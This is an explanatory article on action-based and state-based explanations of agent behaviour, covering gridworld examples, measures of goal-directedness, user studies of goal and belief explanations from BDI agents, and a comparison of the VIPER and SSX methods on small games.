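# Action-based and state-based explanations of agent behaviour, and intermediate goals as explanations

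## What action-based and state-based explanations say

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions one after another. People who build, supervise or work beside agents often want to know why an agent behaved as it did, and two kinds of explanation are common. An action-based explanation gives the action the agent takes, or groups together situations in which it takes the same action. A state-based explanation names the state, or the series of states, that the agent is acting to reach. Much of the research on both is in explainable reinforcement learning, which studies agents that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. Both kinds are also used for hand-programmed robots and for agents built on language models.

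Actions are easier to check than goals, because anyone with a log of the agent's moves can compare a list of actions with the log. The log doesn't record goals, so an observer who names one may have discovered something about the agent or may only have found a convenient way to interpret its behaviour.

### A delivery robot and a door

Suppose a robot is carrying a parcel across an office floor divided into square cells. At each step it tries to move one cell right, left, up or down, and it stays where it is if a wall or crate occupies the next cell. The robot's state describes its situation at one moment, which here means the cell it occupies and whether it still has the parcel. Its policy is the rule, often a trained neural network, that gives its action in every state, or the probability of each action. The probability of action a in state s is usually written π(a | s). When the robot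 follows its policy from some starting state, it produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and the actions taken in them.

The reward is a number that the environment returns after each action, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total. In this example, the reward is 1 when the parcel arrives at the right desk and 0 at every other step. Delivery is therefore the robot's end goal, which it works toward over the whole task. To get there, the robot has to leave the hall through a door three cells to the right and two cells up. Reaching the door earns no reward, but the door is an intermediate goal, or subgoal, which is a state the agent steers toward on the way to its end goal.

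A robot moves right, right, up, right, up. That list of moves is an action-based explanation of what it did. "It is heading for the door" is a state-based explanation of the same moves.

If the floor is open and the robot can enter the door's cell from the left or from below, every shortest route consists of three moves right and two moves up in some order. There are ten such routes, because there are "5 choose 2" ways to place the two upward moves among the five. The list of actions specifies one of these routes, while naming the door doesn't specify which one the robot takes.

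If there were a crate two cells to the right of the start, a robot that executed the list blindly would bump into it on its second move, carry out the remaining moves, and finish one cell to the left of the door. Seven of the ten shortest routes avoid the crate. The state-based explanation, "it is heading for the door", is still true of a robot on any of those seven because it does not specify a route.

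Conversely, someone who knows only the robot's first move may know very little about where it is going. If the robot starts in the leftmost column of a hall ten cells wide and ten cells deep, a first move to the right begins a shortest route to each of the ninety cells in the other columns.

The two kinds of explanation can also be combined. Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022), in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, suggest telling the user the total moves between the agent's current state and the intermediate goal, for instance two steps up and three steps right to reach a door. This adds distance and direction to the name of the door but doesn't specify the order of the moves, so all ten routes fit the explanation.

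An action-based explanation can also be a rule instead of a list. For a robot that always finishes its sideways travel first, the rule could be "move right in any cell to the left of the door's column, and move up in that column." This rule covers many cells at once, but it fails at the crate just as the list does unless someone adds a clause about crates.

### What a state-based explanation is not

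An explanation can mention the state without being state-based in the sense used here. Many methods give feature-based explanations, which identify the parts of the agent's present situation that mattered for its choice, often with a heat map over the image the agent receives. For the robot, such a map might highlight the crate. It shows what the robot is responding to now, but the reader still has to work out where the robot is going.

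Action-based and state-based explanations can each be local or global. A local explanation covers the agent's choice in a particular state, while a global one describes the whole policy. Luss and colleagues use "local" slightly more broadly, for what the policy does within a fixed number of moves from the current state. The list of five moves is local and action-based, while "it leaves every room by the door nearest the addressee" is global and state-based.

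Intermediate goals are also easy to confuse with bottlenecks, which are states that most routes through an environment must cross whatever policy the agent follows. If a hall has only one door, any robot that leaves must use it, so the door is a bottleneck. If the hall has two doors and the robot regularly heads for the left one, that reflects its policy. Luss and colleagues stress this difference for the intermediate goals they extract from a trained policy, which they call strategic states.

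Surveys of the field classify methods by other criteria. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them first by what a method explains (the whole policy, a sequence of interactions or a single action) and then by how it does so. He counts 176 works on policies, 90 on single actions and 13 on sequences. Action-based and state-based methods can fall into the same category. The policy category, for example, includes both decision trees that imitate a policy, a typical action-based method, and summaries made of landmarks that the agent seeks to reach, which are state-based. The single-action category has two large groups, feature importance and methods that justify an action by its expected outcome. The subgoals of Luss and colleagues belong to the second group.

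Saulières also distinguishes policies that people can read directly, such as a set of rules, from post hoc explanations, produced after training for an agent that wasn't built to explain itself. Any post hoc explanation may not fit the agent at all.

### Three tests for an intermediate goal

One reason to call the door an explanation is that hearing about it helps a person predict the robot's behaviour. Researchers mainly measure this by asking the person what the agent will do next (next-action prediction) or which goal it was trained for (goal identification).

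The two tasks favour different explanations. Someone who knows only that the robot is heading for the door by a shortest route can rule out left and down as its first move. Six of the ten routes begin with a move right, so if the robot is equally likely to take any of them, the best guess is "right", which will be wrong four times in ten. Someone with the list makes no mistakes until the crate appears, but is at a disadvantage when asked where the robot is going. A study that uses only one of these tasks therefore cannot show that one kind of explanation is better in general. Of the 238 papers that Saulières places squarely within the field, only 55 report testing their method on users.

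People can also do well with an explanation that is false of the agent, which is why fidelity matters separately. Fidelity is how well an explanation matches what the agent does and what produces its behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn the first half of this into a number. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so is useful for predicting it. Their measure takes a candidate goal, written as a utility function that scores outcomes, and asks how well "the agent is pursuing this goal" predicts the agent's choices compared with random guessing. Since an agent can pursue a goal badly, they construct one model of behaviour for every level of success the agent could have. Each model is as random as that level of success allows, and the one that predicts best supplies the score. For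 a single choice, the score is the average over the agent's actual behaviour of

log p(a | s) − log(1 / number of possible actions),

where p is the probability that the model gives to the action the agent took.

Their example is a mouse that sees cheese to its left or right, with equal probability, and moves one way or the other. If the mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, the best model has an average log-probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for a coin flip, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the most that one two-way choice allows. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 as well, because the measure registers dependence on the cheese in either direction. (MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could give such cases a minus sign.)

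The same kind of arithmetic shows that predicting the robot's short trajectory well is weak evidence for one goal over another in the same direction. A robot that picked each of its five moves at random from the four directions would produce right, right, up, right, up once in 1,024 tries. One that chose at random among the ten shortest routes to the door would produce it once in ten, so the door predicts the moves about a hundred times better than chance. If the goal were instead a desk six cells right and four cells up, across open floor, there would be 210 shortest routes. Ten of them begin with these five moves, which makes one in 21. The door therefore predicts the moves only about twice as well as the desk does.

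Changing the environment helps test these explanations. If the robot is heading for the door, closing it and opening another should change the robot's route. If the door is only an intermediate goal, handing the robot a parcel for someone in the same hall should stop it from going to the door. A robot that still goes there either has acquired a goal of its own at the door or is following a habit.

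Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, ran tests of this kind on GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model that they prompted to move through a grid one step at a time. They reflected, rotated or transposed the layouts of 300 grids, or swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to how closely the agent's moves matched the best possible ones. The agent headed for the goal and did not favour any particular corner of the grid.

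They then added a locked door across the path and a key that opens it. The agent collected the key in all 100 runs. When they removed the door but left the key, which then had no use, the agent collected it in 17% of runs. This is largely what we would expect if the key had been a means to an end, but the agent was still slightly drawn to it. In the grid without a door, 97.2% of the agent's moves were optimal, but 75% of the rest went toward the key. In another grid with two equally short paths, one of which had a useless key on it, the agent picked up the key 67.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

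Arghal and colleagues do not think that behaviour is enough to identify an agent's goal, even with interventions. An agent may miss a goal because it is incapable, and an agent with a different goal may behave as expected while that is useful to it. So they also trained classifiers to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activations. The reconstructions were coarse, but on average 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed one. This suggests that the agent was often pursuing the right goal with an inaccurate internal map. They tried to change its moves by editing activations at a single layer, but this failed. The reconstructed map correlates with the agent's behaviour, but it is still unclear whether it causes that behaviour.

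### Accuracy, power and complexity

*Goal-directedness via explanations*, a sequence of posts on LessWrong, is an attempt to define "goal-directed" precisely enough to analyse arguments about risks from AI. It treats behaviour as goal-directed to the extent that a goal explains it better than other types of explanation do, judged by accuracy, power and complexity. Accuracy is how closely the predicted behaviour matches the observed behaviour. Power is how much the explanation predicts, and over how wide a range of circumstances. Complexity is how much one has to specify to state the explanation and get predictions from it, and less is better.

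The robot's list of moves describes one run exactly but is almost useless for any other. Giving the door as the explanation is less accurate about the order of the moves, but it takes only one word and applies from any cell in the hall. The list is still better for a user who wants to step out of the robot's way in the next two seconds.

All three criteria are necessary, because it is easy to find a goal that fits the robot's behaviour. A reward given only for the exact trajectory the robot took makes that trajectory optimal, but writing down the reward takes as long as writing down the moves. A reward that is the same whatever the robot does makes every behaviour optimal, so it can't be used to predict what the robot will do. A goal is useful when a small increase in its complexity makes it much more accurate, and when rival explanations of similar length do worse. This comparison depends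 on the language used. The door is a simple goal for someone who has the word "door", but less simple for someone who has to give its coordinates and describe how the robot gets through.

These criteria are limited because they reward usefulness. Under them, a short rule that reproduces the robot's moves counts as a better explanation than the long program the robot is actually running. The criteria can justify an observer in talking about a goal, but determining whether the goal is the agent's own requires interventions and inspection of what produces the behaviour.

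The goal that best predicts an agent's behaviour can be the wrong one. A wasp that flies into a trap baited with sugar water behaves exactly as if it were trying to get into the trap. The goal of getting sugar looks like a worse predictor, since the wasp ends up with no more sugar to collect. We can fix this by adding a mistaken belief to the explanation, so that the wasp is after sugar but does not register that it can't get out. A robot that drives up to a locked door needs the same kind of explanation. However, the belief has to count toward the complexity of the explanation, because sufficiently contrived false beliefs could probably make almost any behaviour look like the pursuit of some simple goal.

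## Robots and virtual agents that give a goal or a belief as their reason

If a programmer has written an agent's goals into it, nobody has to guess them. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program that stores beliefs, desires and intentions. Beliefs are statements about its surroundings that the program treats as true, desires are its objectives, which researchers in this area mostly call "goals", and intentions are its current courses of action. The agent chooses actions by checking its goals against its beliefs. When a user asks why it did something, it can look up the entries that produced the action and put them into a sentence. The terms come from everyday psychology, but a BDI agent doesn't need to believe or want anything in the way a person does.

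### Two explanations of one action

Designers often represent a BDI agent's reasoning as a goal tree. The main goal at the top branches into subgoals, which branch further, down to actions the agent can carry out directly. A subgoal or action can have a condition, a belief the agent must hold before adopting the subgoal or performing the action.

*Explaining Robot Behaviour* (Kaptein, 2020) describes a tree for a small humanoid robot, a Nao, that was meant to help children manage type 1 diabetes. The tree resembles a treatment plan that health-care professionals provided. One part is for teaching a child who is in the mood to learn, and another is for cheering up a child who is sad. If the conditions for several actions hold, the agent picks one of those actions at random. If no action's conditions hold, it does nothing until its beliefs change.

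One of the robot's nine actions is to tell a fictional child called Jimmy to take dextrose, a sugar, when he is having a "hypo" (a blood glucose level below 4.0 millimoles per litre). For a goal-based explanation, the program goes up the tree from this action to the nearest goal, which is to teach Jimmy how to cope with hypos. For a belief-based explanation, it takes the condition directly above the action: Jimmy doesn't yet know how to correct his blood sugar during a hypo. Each explanation uses only one entry from the path between the action and the main goal.

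The goal-based explanation is state-based, and Jimmy being able to cope with hypos is an intermediate goal on the way to the top goal in the tree. The belief-based explanation is closer to a feature-based one because it identifies the part of the present situation that triggered the action. Unlike a heat map, it can reveal a mistake. If Jimmy learned about dextrose last week, a parent who hears the belief can correct it, but would have no reason to suspect a mistake after hearing only the goal.

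A program could also use other entries in the tree. Harbers, Broekens and colleagues, in *Guidelines for Developing Explainable Cognitive Models*, considered the goal two levels above the action, the belief at that higher level, and the goal or action that comes next. They didn't want to recite the whole path, because in a large tree it would be long and mostly irrelevant. (A kitchen assistant discussed later offers explanations at several levels of detail.)

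### Goals or beliefs

Kaptein compared the two explanations with 19 children aged 8 to 11 and 19 parents at a camp for children with diabetes. The robot described each of its nine actions and read out both explanations, which also appeared on a screen. Participants marked the one that better helped them understand why the robot had acted. The median child chose the goal for six of the nine actions and the median parent for seven. Both groups chose goals significantly more often than chance, and the difference between the groups was also significant (p = 0.042).

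Kaptein suggests two reasons for this difference. Adults may want to know the purpose of any instruction, while children assume it will be useful some day. Alternatively, the children may have been keener to take the robot's point of view, which would make its beliefs easier to understand. The experiment can't show which reason is right, and the difference is one action in nine between two small groups.

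Everyone at the camp knew a lot about diabetes, which may have favoured goals. Harbers and colleagues compared people who did and didn't know the task, using virtual characters from training simulations. Eight instructors from the Royal Netherlands Navy played through a fire on board a ship for about 20 minutes. For each of 12 actions by the characters, they chose the explanation that would most help a trainee from two goals and two beliefs. In another study, 20 people unfamiliar with firefighting heard about a house fire and chose explanations for 16 of the leading firefighter's actions, each from three goals and one belief. Averaged over the actions, the instructors chose a belief about 25% of the time and the newcomers about 64%, although the newcomers had fewer beliefs to choose from.

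Harbers and colleagues think newcomers may benefit more from beliefs because they can't infer them from the context, while experts may pay more attention to the bigger picture. However, the two studies also covered different kinds of action. The table gives the share of choices that were beliefs, grouped by how the action relates to the goal above it.

| Relation of the action to its goal | Navy instructors | Newcomers |
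|---|---|---|
| The agent must do all of the steps, in any order | 17% | 50% |
| The agent must do all of the steps, in a fixed order | 28% | 34% |
| The agent must do exactly one of several alternatives | not included | 85% |
| The agent does the step only under certain conditions | not included | 97% |

If we count only the two kinds of action that both studies included, the newcomers' share falls from 64% to 43%, so expertise probably explains less of the gap than the overall figures suggest. The high shares in the last two rows make sense. When an agent has several ways to reach a goal, the goal is the same whichever way it picks, so something else must explain the choice, such as a belief that one of the staircases is on fire.

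*User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents*, by Broekens, Harbers and colleagues, used a task that its 30 participants already knew, making pancakes. Each participant rated explanations of 11 actions by a virtual cook. Ten participants saw the nearest goal each time, ten saw the triggering belief, and ten saw the next goal or action. On a scale from 1 to 5, usefulness averaged about 3.0 for the nearest goal, 2.6 for the belief and 2.3 for the next goal or action. The next goal or action scored highest, at 3.4, for actions that the cook could do in any order, but it scored 2.0 or less for the other actions.

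Even the nearest goal did only moderately well, since 3 is the midpoint of the scale. The participants also saw the cook's goal tree and marked the entries they would use themselves. They chose 1.7 entries per action on average, often both a belief and a goal. Broekens and colleagues concluded that the nearest goal is the most important default but that every action seems to need at least one more entry.

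### What the listener wants to know

Much of this work draws on the psychologist Bertram Malle's account of how people explain one another's behaviour. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Agent Behavior* (Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer, 2011) uses a framework with four modes of explanation. Unintentional behaviour is explained by causes, as when an alarm wakes someone up. People mostly explain intentional behaviour by giving reasons, the actor's beliefs and goals. They can also give the history of those beliefs and goals, or the factors that enabled the actor to succeed. Explanations drawn from goal trees give reasons. Kaptein's robot, for instance, has its goals because a designer put them there, but its explanations leave out this history.

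In *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition*, Kopecka, Such and Luck summarise how Malle distinguishes goals from beliefs as reasons. Listeners can often infer a goal from the action itself, because people in familiar situations tend to want similar things. Beliefs are harder to infer because they depend on what the actor has noticed and considered. Speakers also cite beliefs when they want to make the actor look rational.

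The psychologists John McClure and Denis Hilton make a related point in the title of a 1998 paper, *Are Goals or Preconditions Better Explanations? It Depends on the Question*. A goal is a good answer when someone asks what an action was for, but a precondition, such as having the money, is better when they ask how the action was possible. The conditions in a goal tree are often preconditions of this kind, so we should expect neither goals nor beliefs to be the better explanation in every case.

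In *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* (Winikoff and Sidorenko, 2023), participants imagined a phone assistant called SAM that knows its user gets home on foot, by bicycle or by bus. The user typically walks or cycles, but today SAM has bought a bus ticket without asking. Surprised, the user presses a button for an explanation, presumably to find out why SAM chose the bus over the usual options.

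Winikoff and Sidorenko built five explanations from four kinds of statement:

- beliefs, such as that no bicycle was available
- a "valuing", which says what was good about the option chosen, here that the bus was faster than walking and that speed matters most to the user
- a goal, which was to allow the user to catch the bus
- a link, which says that buying a ticket was necessary for taking the bus

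Participants liked the combination of beliefs and valuing best. The valuing alone and the full set of four came next, with no significant difference between them. Beliefs alone and beliefs with the goal came last. In a statistical model of the rankings, including the valuing multiplied by about 11 the odds that participants would prefer an explanation, compared with 2.3 for beliefs and 1.7 for the goal. The effects of beliefs and the goal didn't differ significantly. Including the link reduced the odds by more than two thirds, but only the longest explanation had a link, so participants may have been reacting to its length.

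Winikoff and Sidorenko conclude that single-factor explanations, which several earlier systems used, are too short. This is true of the two single-factor explanations they tested, since participants preferred beliefs and valuing together to either alone. But participants also preferred the valuing alone to the longer explanation that gave beliefs and the goal, so what an explanation contained mattered more than how many parts it had. None of the five explanations tested gave the goal by itself. The goal they used was also very close to the action, as "I want you to be able to catch the bus" adds little to "I bought you a bus ticket". These results therefore don't show how participants would have judged a goal higher in the tree, such as getting the user home quickly.

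Kopecka and colleagues tested goals and beliefs separately and together, on a much larger sample. In August 2023 they surveyed people in the UK about a domestic robot, and kept 468 responses after excluding careless ones. Each participant read explanations of 28 actions, one per action, and rated each explanation's usefulness from 1 to 7. Seven explanations gave a belief, seven gave a goal, seven gave both, and seven only restated the action as a baseline. For example, the belief-based explanation for preparing a meal was that it was close to a usual mealtime.

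Adding up the seven ratings of each kind of explanation gives a score between 7 and 49. The median was 42 for explanations with both a goal and a belief, 38 for beliefs, 36 for goals and 20 for the baseline. All the differences were significant except the one between beliefs and goals. For 64% of participants, the combined explanation scored highest or tied for highest.

The baseline is an action-based explanation, but these results don't show that action-based explanations are generally worse. The participants had just read what the robot did, so repeating it told them nothing new. A rule that covered many situations, or a list of what the robot would do next, might have done better. The combined explanation had the advantage of being longer and containing everything in the other two. A fairer test of whether goals and beliefs complement each other would compare it with explanations that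 give two beliefs or two goals.

Kopecka and colleagues then subtracted each participant's baseline score from their other scores, to correct for a general tendency to like explanations. With this correction, beliefs scored significantly higher than goals. Subtracting the same number from two scores doesn't change the difference between them, but the test also changed. It now ranked three kinds of explanation instead of four and made fewer comparisons. It is safer to treat beliefs and goals as nearly tied.

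They had also predicted, following Malle, that people who saw the robot as rational would favour beliefs, but these people gave higher ratings to beliefs, goals and combined explanations. People who saw the robot as autonomous gave higher ratings to beliefs and combined explanations, but not to goals alone. People with a more positive attitude toward the robot rated everything as more useful, including the baseline. Usefulness ratings therefore partly reflect how much people like the robot, as well as what they have learned about it.

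People also attribute purposes to machines that don't state any. Gyevnar and colleagues (2025) report this for self-driving cars in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*. This gives designers a reason to state the car's real goal, because passengers and bystanders may otherwise assume one it doesn't have.

### Inferring a goal from an action, and an action from a goal

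Hearing a goal tells listeners little if they can work it out from what they see. Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026), in *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, measured how people make such inferences without an explanation. In their first experiment, 60 participants viewed pictures of five coloured blocks. In some trials, participants saw a person's hand picking up a block and judged which of two final arrangements the person was aiming for. In others, they saw the initial and final arrangements and judged which of two actions the person had taken first. These tasks resemble goal identification and next-action prediction, but they involve a person rather than an artificial agent.

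Shah and colleagues compared the answers with a computer model that assumes people tend to act efficiently. It searches for plans that lead from the initial arrangement to a given final one, and simulates gravity to check what happens to the blocks. The probability of a plan π, given a goal, is then proportional to

exp(−κ × cost of π),

where the cost is the kinetic energy of the movements and κ controls how strongly the model favours cheap plans. To infer an action, the model holds the goal fixed and compares the most probable plan that starts with each candidate. If these plans cost 2 and 3 units and κ is 1, for example, it favours the cheaper one by 73% to 27%. To infer a goal, it holds the action fixed and asks how probable the best plan containing that action is among the plans for each final arrangement. An action that is a sensible start for one arrangement and a detour for the other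 points to the first.

The model's preferences correlated strongly with the participants' across both kinds of trial (r = 0.88). A version without gravity did significantly worse, as did simple rules such as choosing the final arrangement that moves the blocks the shortest distance. Gravity matters because a person can sometimes pull out one block and let the blocks it supported drop into place. An observer who ignored this would see the action as a poor way of reaching the goal. The model also did better than a version of ChatGPT given the same problems.

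The experiment helps to explain why stating a goal is sometimes redundant and sometimes valuable. Shah and colleagues gave their participants a familiar body, familiar objects and only two options. Someone watching an unfamiliar robot may not know what is easy for it or which goals it could have. Inferring a goal from behaviour also depends on the assumption that the robot acts efficiently, which may be false. In those cases, hearing the goal should help more. None of this has been tested with explanations from BDI agents. A program that infers an agent's intentions from its recorded behaviour, discussed in a later section, faces the same difficulty.

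### Goals that a designer wrote

The main advantage of a BDI agent is that its explanations can be faithful by construction, because it can report the goal and belief that led to an action instead of inferring them from its behaviour. But the explanation still depends on how developers word the goal. In the diabetes system that Kaptein helped to build, developers wrote a description of each goal, and the program added standard phrases before and after it. The program could then say that it was asking a quiz question because it hoped the child would learn when to ask for help. A misleading description would have produced a misleading explanation even if the program had selected the right goal.

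The designer also decides where an action goes in the tree. Harbers and colleagues point out that two agents can behave identically but explain the same action differently because their trees differ. Suppose one designer puts "open the window" under "clear the smoke" and another puts it under "prepare an escape route". If both agents open the window under the same conditions, we can't tell from a log of their actions which goal each one has. With a BDI agent, we can find out by reading the program.

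An agent trained by reward has no such tree, and nothing in its policy has a label like "teach Jimmy to cope with hypos". The user studies can't show whether a trained policy contains anything that works like a goal, because the researchers supplied the goals in all of them. Kaptein's Nao described actions from a prepared list, and Winikoff and Sidorenko's assistant existed only in a story. Kopecka and colleagues wrote a goal tree for a robot that the participants never met.

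These studies also measured preferences and ratings of usefulness, and none checked whether participants could predict what the agent would do next. A preferred explanation doesn't necessarily have the effect its designers want. Kaptein reports a later trial in which children aged 6 to 14 used the diabetes system for two and a half to three months. The system alternated between explanations based on its reasoning, explanations that used emotions, and no explanation. The children followed its suggestions for what to do next more often when it gave no explanation.

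## Strategic states compared with decision rules in a small Pac-Man game

A trained network has no goal tree to look up, so an explanation of it has to start from its behaviour. VIPER and Strategic State eXplanation (SSX) are two post hoc methods for doing this. VIPER copies a policy into decision rules, which group states by the action the agent takes in them. SSX, the method of Luss and colleagues, divides the states into regions and picks out the states through which the agent tends to leave each region. Luss and colleagues compared the two methods by showing people explanations of a simplified Pac-Man player and asking what the player was trying to do.

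### How VIPER turns a policy into rules

VIPER produces a decision tree, in which the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions about the state lead to an action. For the delivery robot, the first question might be whether it is left of the door's column, and "yes" might lead straight to "move right". Each path through the tree is a rule that covers every state with the same answers.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER as a tool for verification, which means proving that a policy has some desirable property, such as never losing a game. Such proofs are usually impractical for a deep network but feasible for a tree. VIPER needs a trained network, called the oracle, and its Q-function. Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the oracle's policy. V(s) is the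 same total if the agent follows the oracle's policy from the start. The method works as follows:

1. Run the oracle and record the states it visits, with the action it takes in each.
2. Draw a sample from these records, in which the chance of drawing a state is proportional to V(s) − min Q(s, a), the gap between the oracle's action and the worst one available.
3. Fit a decision tree to the sample with a standard algorithm.
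4. Let the tree control the agent, record the states it reaches, and label each with the action the oracle would have taken there. Add these to the records.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds and keep the best tree.

Step 4 is necessary because a tree that makes a mistake can end up in states the oracle never visits, and it has to learn what to do there. VIPER takes this step from an earlier method called DAGGER. The weighting in step 2 is new. Suppose a wrong move in a cell beside a staircase would reduce the robot's expected reward from 0.9 to 0, while a wrong move in the open hall would reduce it by only 0.02. VIPER is then 45 times as likely to draw a record of the staircase cell as a record of a cell in the open hall.

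Bastani and colleagues use a small artificial environment to show that a method that only counts disagreements with the oracle can choose a bad policy. It would choose a policy that always moves left, which agrees with the oracle in almost every state it visits but earns nothing. A policy that always moves right earns nearly the maximum reward, even though it disagrees with the oracle much more often.

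The weighting also keeps the trees small. VIPER's trees were about a tenth the size of DAGGER's, and trees with fewer than 1,000 nodes performed perfectly on three tasks: the Atari game Pong (with the positions of the ball and paddles as input instead of pixels), a simplified Pong, and balancing a pole on a moving cart. In the simplified Pong, the verification procedure found a situation where the tree would lose. After Bastani and colleagues made the paddle slightly longer, they proved that the tree would never lose.

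These are good results for verification, but explanation has different requirements. VIPER's weighting puts little emphasis on matching the oracle's action in states where a wrong action would lose little reward. A tree could therefore earn as much reward as the oracle and still mislead someone using it to predict the oracle's next move. A person also can't take in a tree with hundreds of nodes. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees, although much smaller than DAGGER's, are not the best available compromise between size and performance.

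VIPER is nevertheless a reasonable representative of action-based explanation. Saulières lists 34 works that imitate an opaque policy with a more readable one, and half of them use decision trees. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends VIPER to environments with several agents.

### How SSX finds strategic states

SSX begins with the likelihood f(s, s′) that the agent, following its policy, goes from state s to state s′ in one move. It gives this step the length −log f(s, s′). Adding these lengths is equivalent to multiplying the likelihoods, so the shortest path between two states is also the most likely one. For example, two steps with a likelihood of 0.9 each have a total length of 0.21 and a combined likelihood of 0.81, so SSX ranks them as a shorter path than a single step with a likelihood of 0.5, which has a length of 0.69.

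SSX then has to divide the states into clusters, which Luss and colleagues call meta-states. Both this step and the choice of strategic states use a count of "out-paths". For a state s in a meta-state Φ, the count is

C(s, Φ) = Σ (s′ in Φ, s′ ≠ s) Σ (s″ outside Φ) 1[s ∈ T(s′, s″)],

where T(s′, s″) is the set of states on the most likely path from s′ to s″, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. In words, SSX takes every path from another state in the cluster to a state outside it, and counts how many of these paths go through s.

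Suppose five cells lie in a line: a1, a2, door, b1, b2. If the cluster is {a1, a2, door}, two paths out of it start at a1 and two at a2. All four go through the door, so the door scores 4. Only the two paths from a1 go through a2, so a2 scores 2. No path from another cell in the cluster goes through a1, so a1 scores 0.

The scores depend on where the cluster ends. If it contained only a1 and a2, then a2 would be the way out and would score 3, since there would be three cells outside to reach from a1. SSX therefore needs a sensible way to choose the clusters. It looks for the set of meta-states that minimises

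Σ (over meta-states Φ) Σ (s in Φ) [(s − c_Φ)² − η C(s, Φ)].

The first term is the squared distance between a state and the centre of its cluster, c_Φ. SSX measures this distance in new coordinates rather than on the game board. These coordinates place states close together if the policy connects them well, and they come from the eigenvectors of the Laplacian, a matrix that describes how the states are connected. The second term draws a state into a cluster if many paths out of that cluster go through it, and η sets the weight of this term. SSX starts with a random assignment, moves each state to the cluster that suits it best, and recalculates the centres. It repeats the last two steps until the total changes by no more than a small amount.

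Finally, SSX chooses strategic states g₁, …, g_m in each meta-state to maximise

Σ C(g_i, Φ) − λ Σ (i < j) max(γ(g_i, g_j), γ(g_j, g_i)).

The first sum favours states on many out-paths. The second is a penalty, scaled by λ, that should keep the chosen states apart. It only does this if γ is the likelihood of the best path between two states, which is low when they are far apart. If γ were the length of the path, the formula would favour states next to each other.

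SSX adds strategic states one at a time. On the line of five cells, it picks the door first, for a score of 4. If the agent always moves right, the likelihood of getting from a2 to the door is 1, so adding a2 changes the score by 2 − λ. With λ = 1 the pair scores 5, so a2 is worth adding, but with λ = 3 it scores 3, less than the door alone. Luss and colleagues prove that the objective has diminishing returns, meaning that a given state never adds more to a larger selection than to a smaller one contained in it. They therefore pick states one by one instead of trying every combination. In the meta-state that contains the agent's end goal, the end goal is the only strategic state.

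### Rooms, keys and ghosts

Luss and colleagues first applied SSX to Four Rooms, a maze on an 11 by 11 grid with the goal in the upper right corner. The state is just the agent's position, so SSX could use every state at once. The four meta-states matched the four rooms almost perfectly, and the strategic states were the two doors of each room. From the two rooms next to the goal's room, the agent could reach the goal through either door, but SSX ranked the direct door first.

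VIPER's rules for the same policy sort the cells into four groups by action (up, down, left or right). The groups are scattered around the maze, and in the lower left room the cells for one action split up the cells for another. Luss and colleagues find it hard to describe what the cells in each group have in common, though they accept that rules can be informative when the state consists of continuous quantities. VIPER's map still helps more with predicting the next action, because a person can find the agent's cell and read off its move.

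The meta-states match the rooms neatly partly because the researchers chose the number of meta-states "to satisfy human understanding", and only four could match the four rooms exactly. The match is therefore not enough to conclude that the policy itself divides the maze into four.

Most games have too many states for SSX to consider them all, so for these games it uses a local approximation, which contains only the states within N moves of the situation the user wants explained. With five possible actions, eight moves could in principle lead to 390,625 states. In minipacman, the small Pac-Man game, the number grows as if there were only two or three actions per move, because Pac-Man and the ghost often return to earlier positions. That would give between 256 and 6,561 states after eight moves. A larger board doesn't increase the number, since the approximation includes only nearby states.

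In Door-Key, an agent must go through a door to reach a goal in the next room. Luss and colleagues trained one policy with a locked door and a key, and another with a closed but unlocked door. They ran SSX with N = 6 at several points along one path for each policy. For the locked door, the strategic states showed the agent facing the key, getting it, and later using it to open the door. For the unlocked door, the strategic states showed the agent facing the door, going through it and reaching the goal.

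In the unlocked version, the agent's first strategic state has it facing the door from some distance away, though we might expect it to be closer. Luss and colleagues reply that SSX explains the policy, not human intuition. But they also note that in the locked version, the starting point limits how close to the key a strategic state can be. A user who sees "facing the door" can't tell whether the state is a milestone for the agent or the door was just too many moves away.

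Rerunning SSX with a larger N would help settle this. Luss and colleagues varied N from 3 to 6 in minipacman and compared the main strategic state for the same starting board. Pac-Man's position differed by between 0.70 and 1.29 squares on average, depending on the two values of N compared. The ghost's position differed by up to 2.59 squares, but the ghost moves at random. When they kept N fixed and removed three random pieces of food from the starting board, Pac-Man's position in the strategic state changed by 0.63 squares on average.

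The comparison across values of N, which they describe as a measure of faithfulness, measures consistency, because it compares SSX's outputs with each other. To test faithfulness, we could run the policy many times and record how often the agent reaches the strategic state. We could also change the board so that reaching the state is no longer useful, as Arghal and colleagues did when they removed the locked door but left the key.

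Minipacman has a 10 by 7 board with one ghost, food, and a pill that makes the ghost edible. Luss and colleagues trained two neural networks to play it. Eat was rewarded for eating all the food but not for eating the ghost, while Hunt was rewarded for eating the ghost but not for eating food. They ran SSX with a move limit that they give as both eight and six.

The strategic states for the two policies looked different. Under Eat, Pac-Man collected food, kept away from the ghost and ignored the pill. In one case Pac-Man had already eaten the pill, so the ghost was harmless and edible, but Pac-Man still headed for more food. Under Hunt, Pac-Man ate the pill and moved toward the ghost. When the ghost was too close to the pill, Pac-Man retreated over squares it had already visited, apparently to wait for the ghost to leave.

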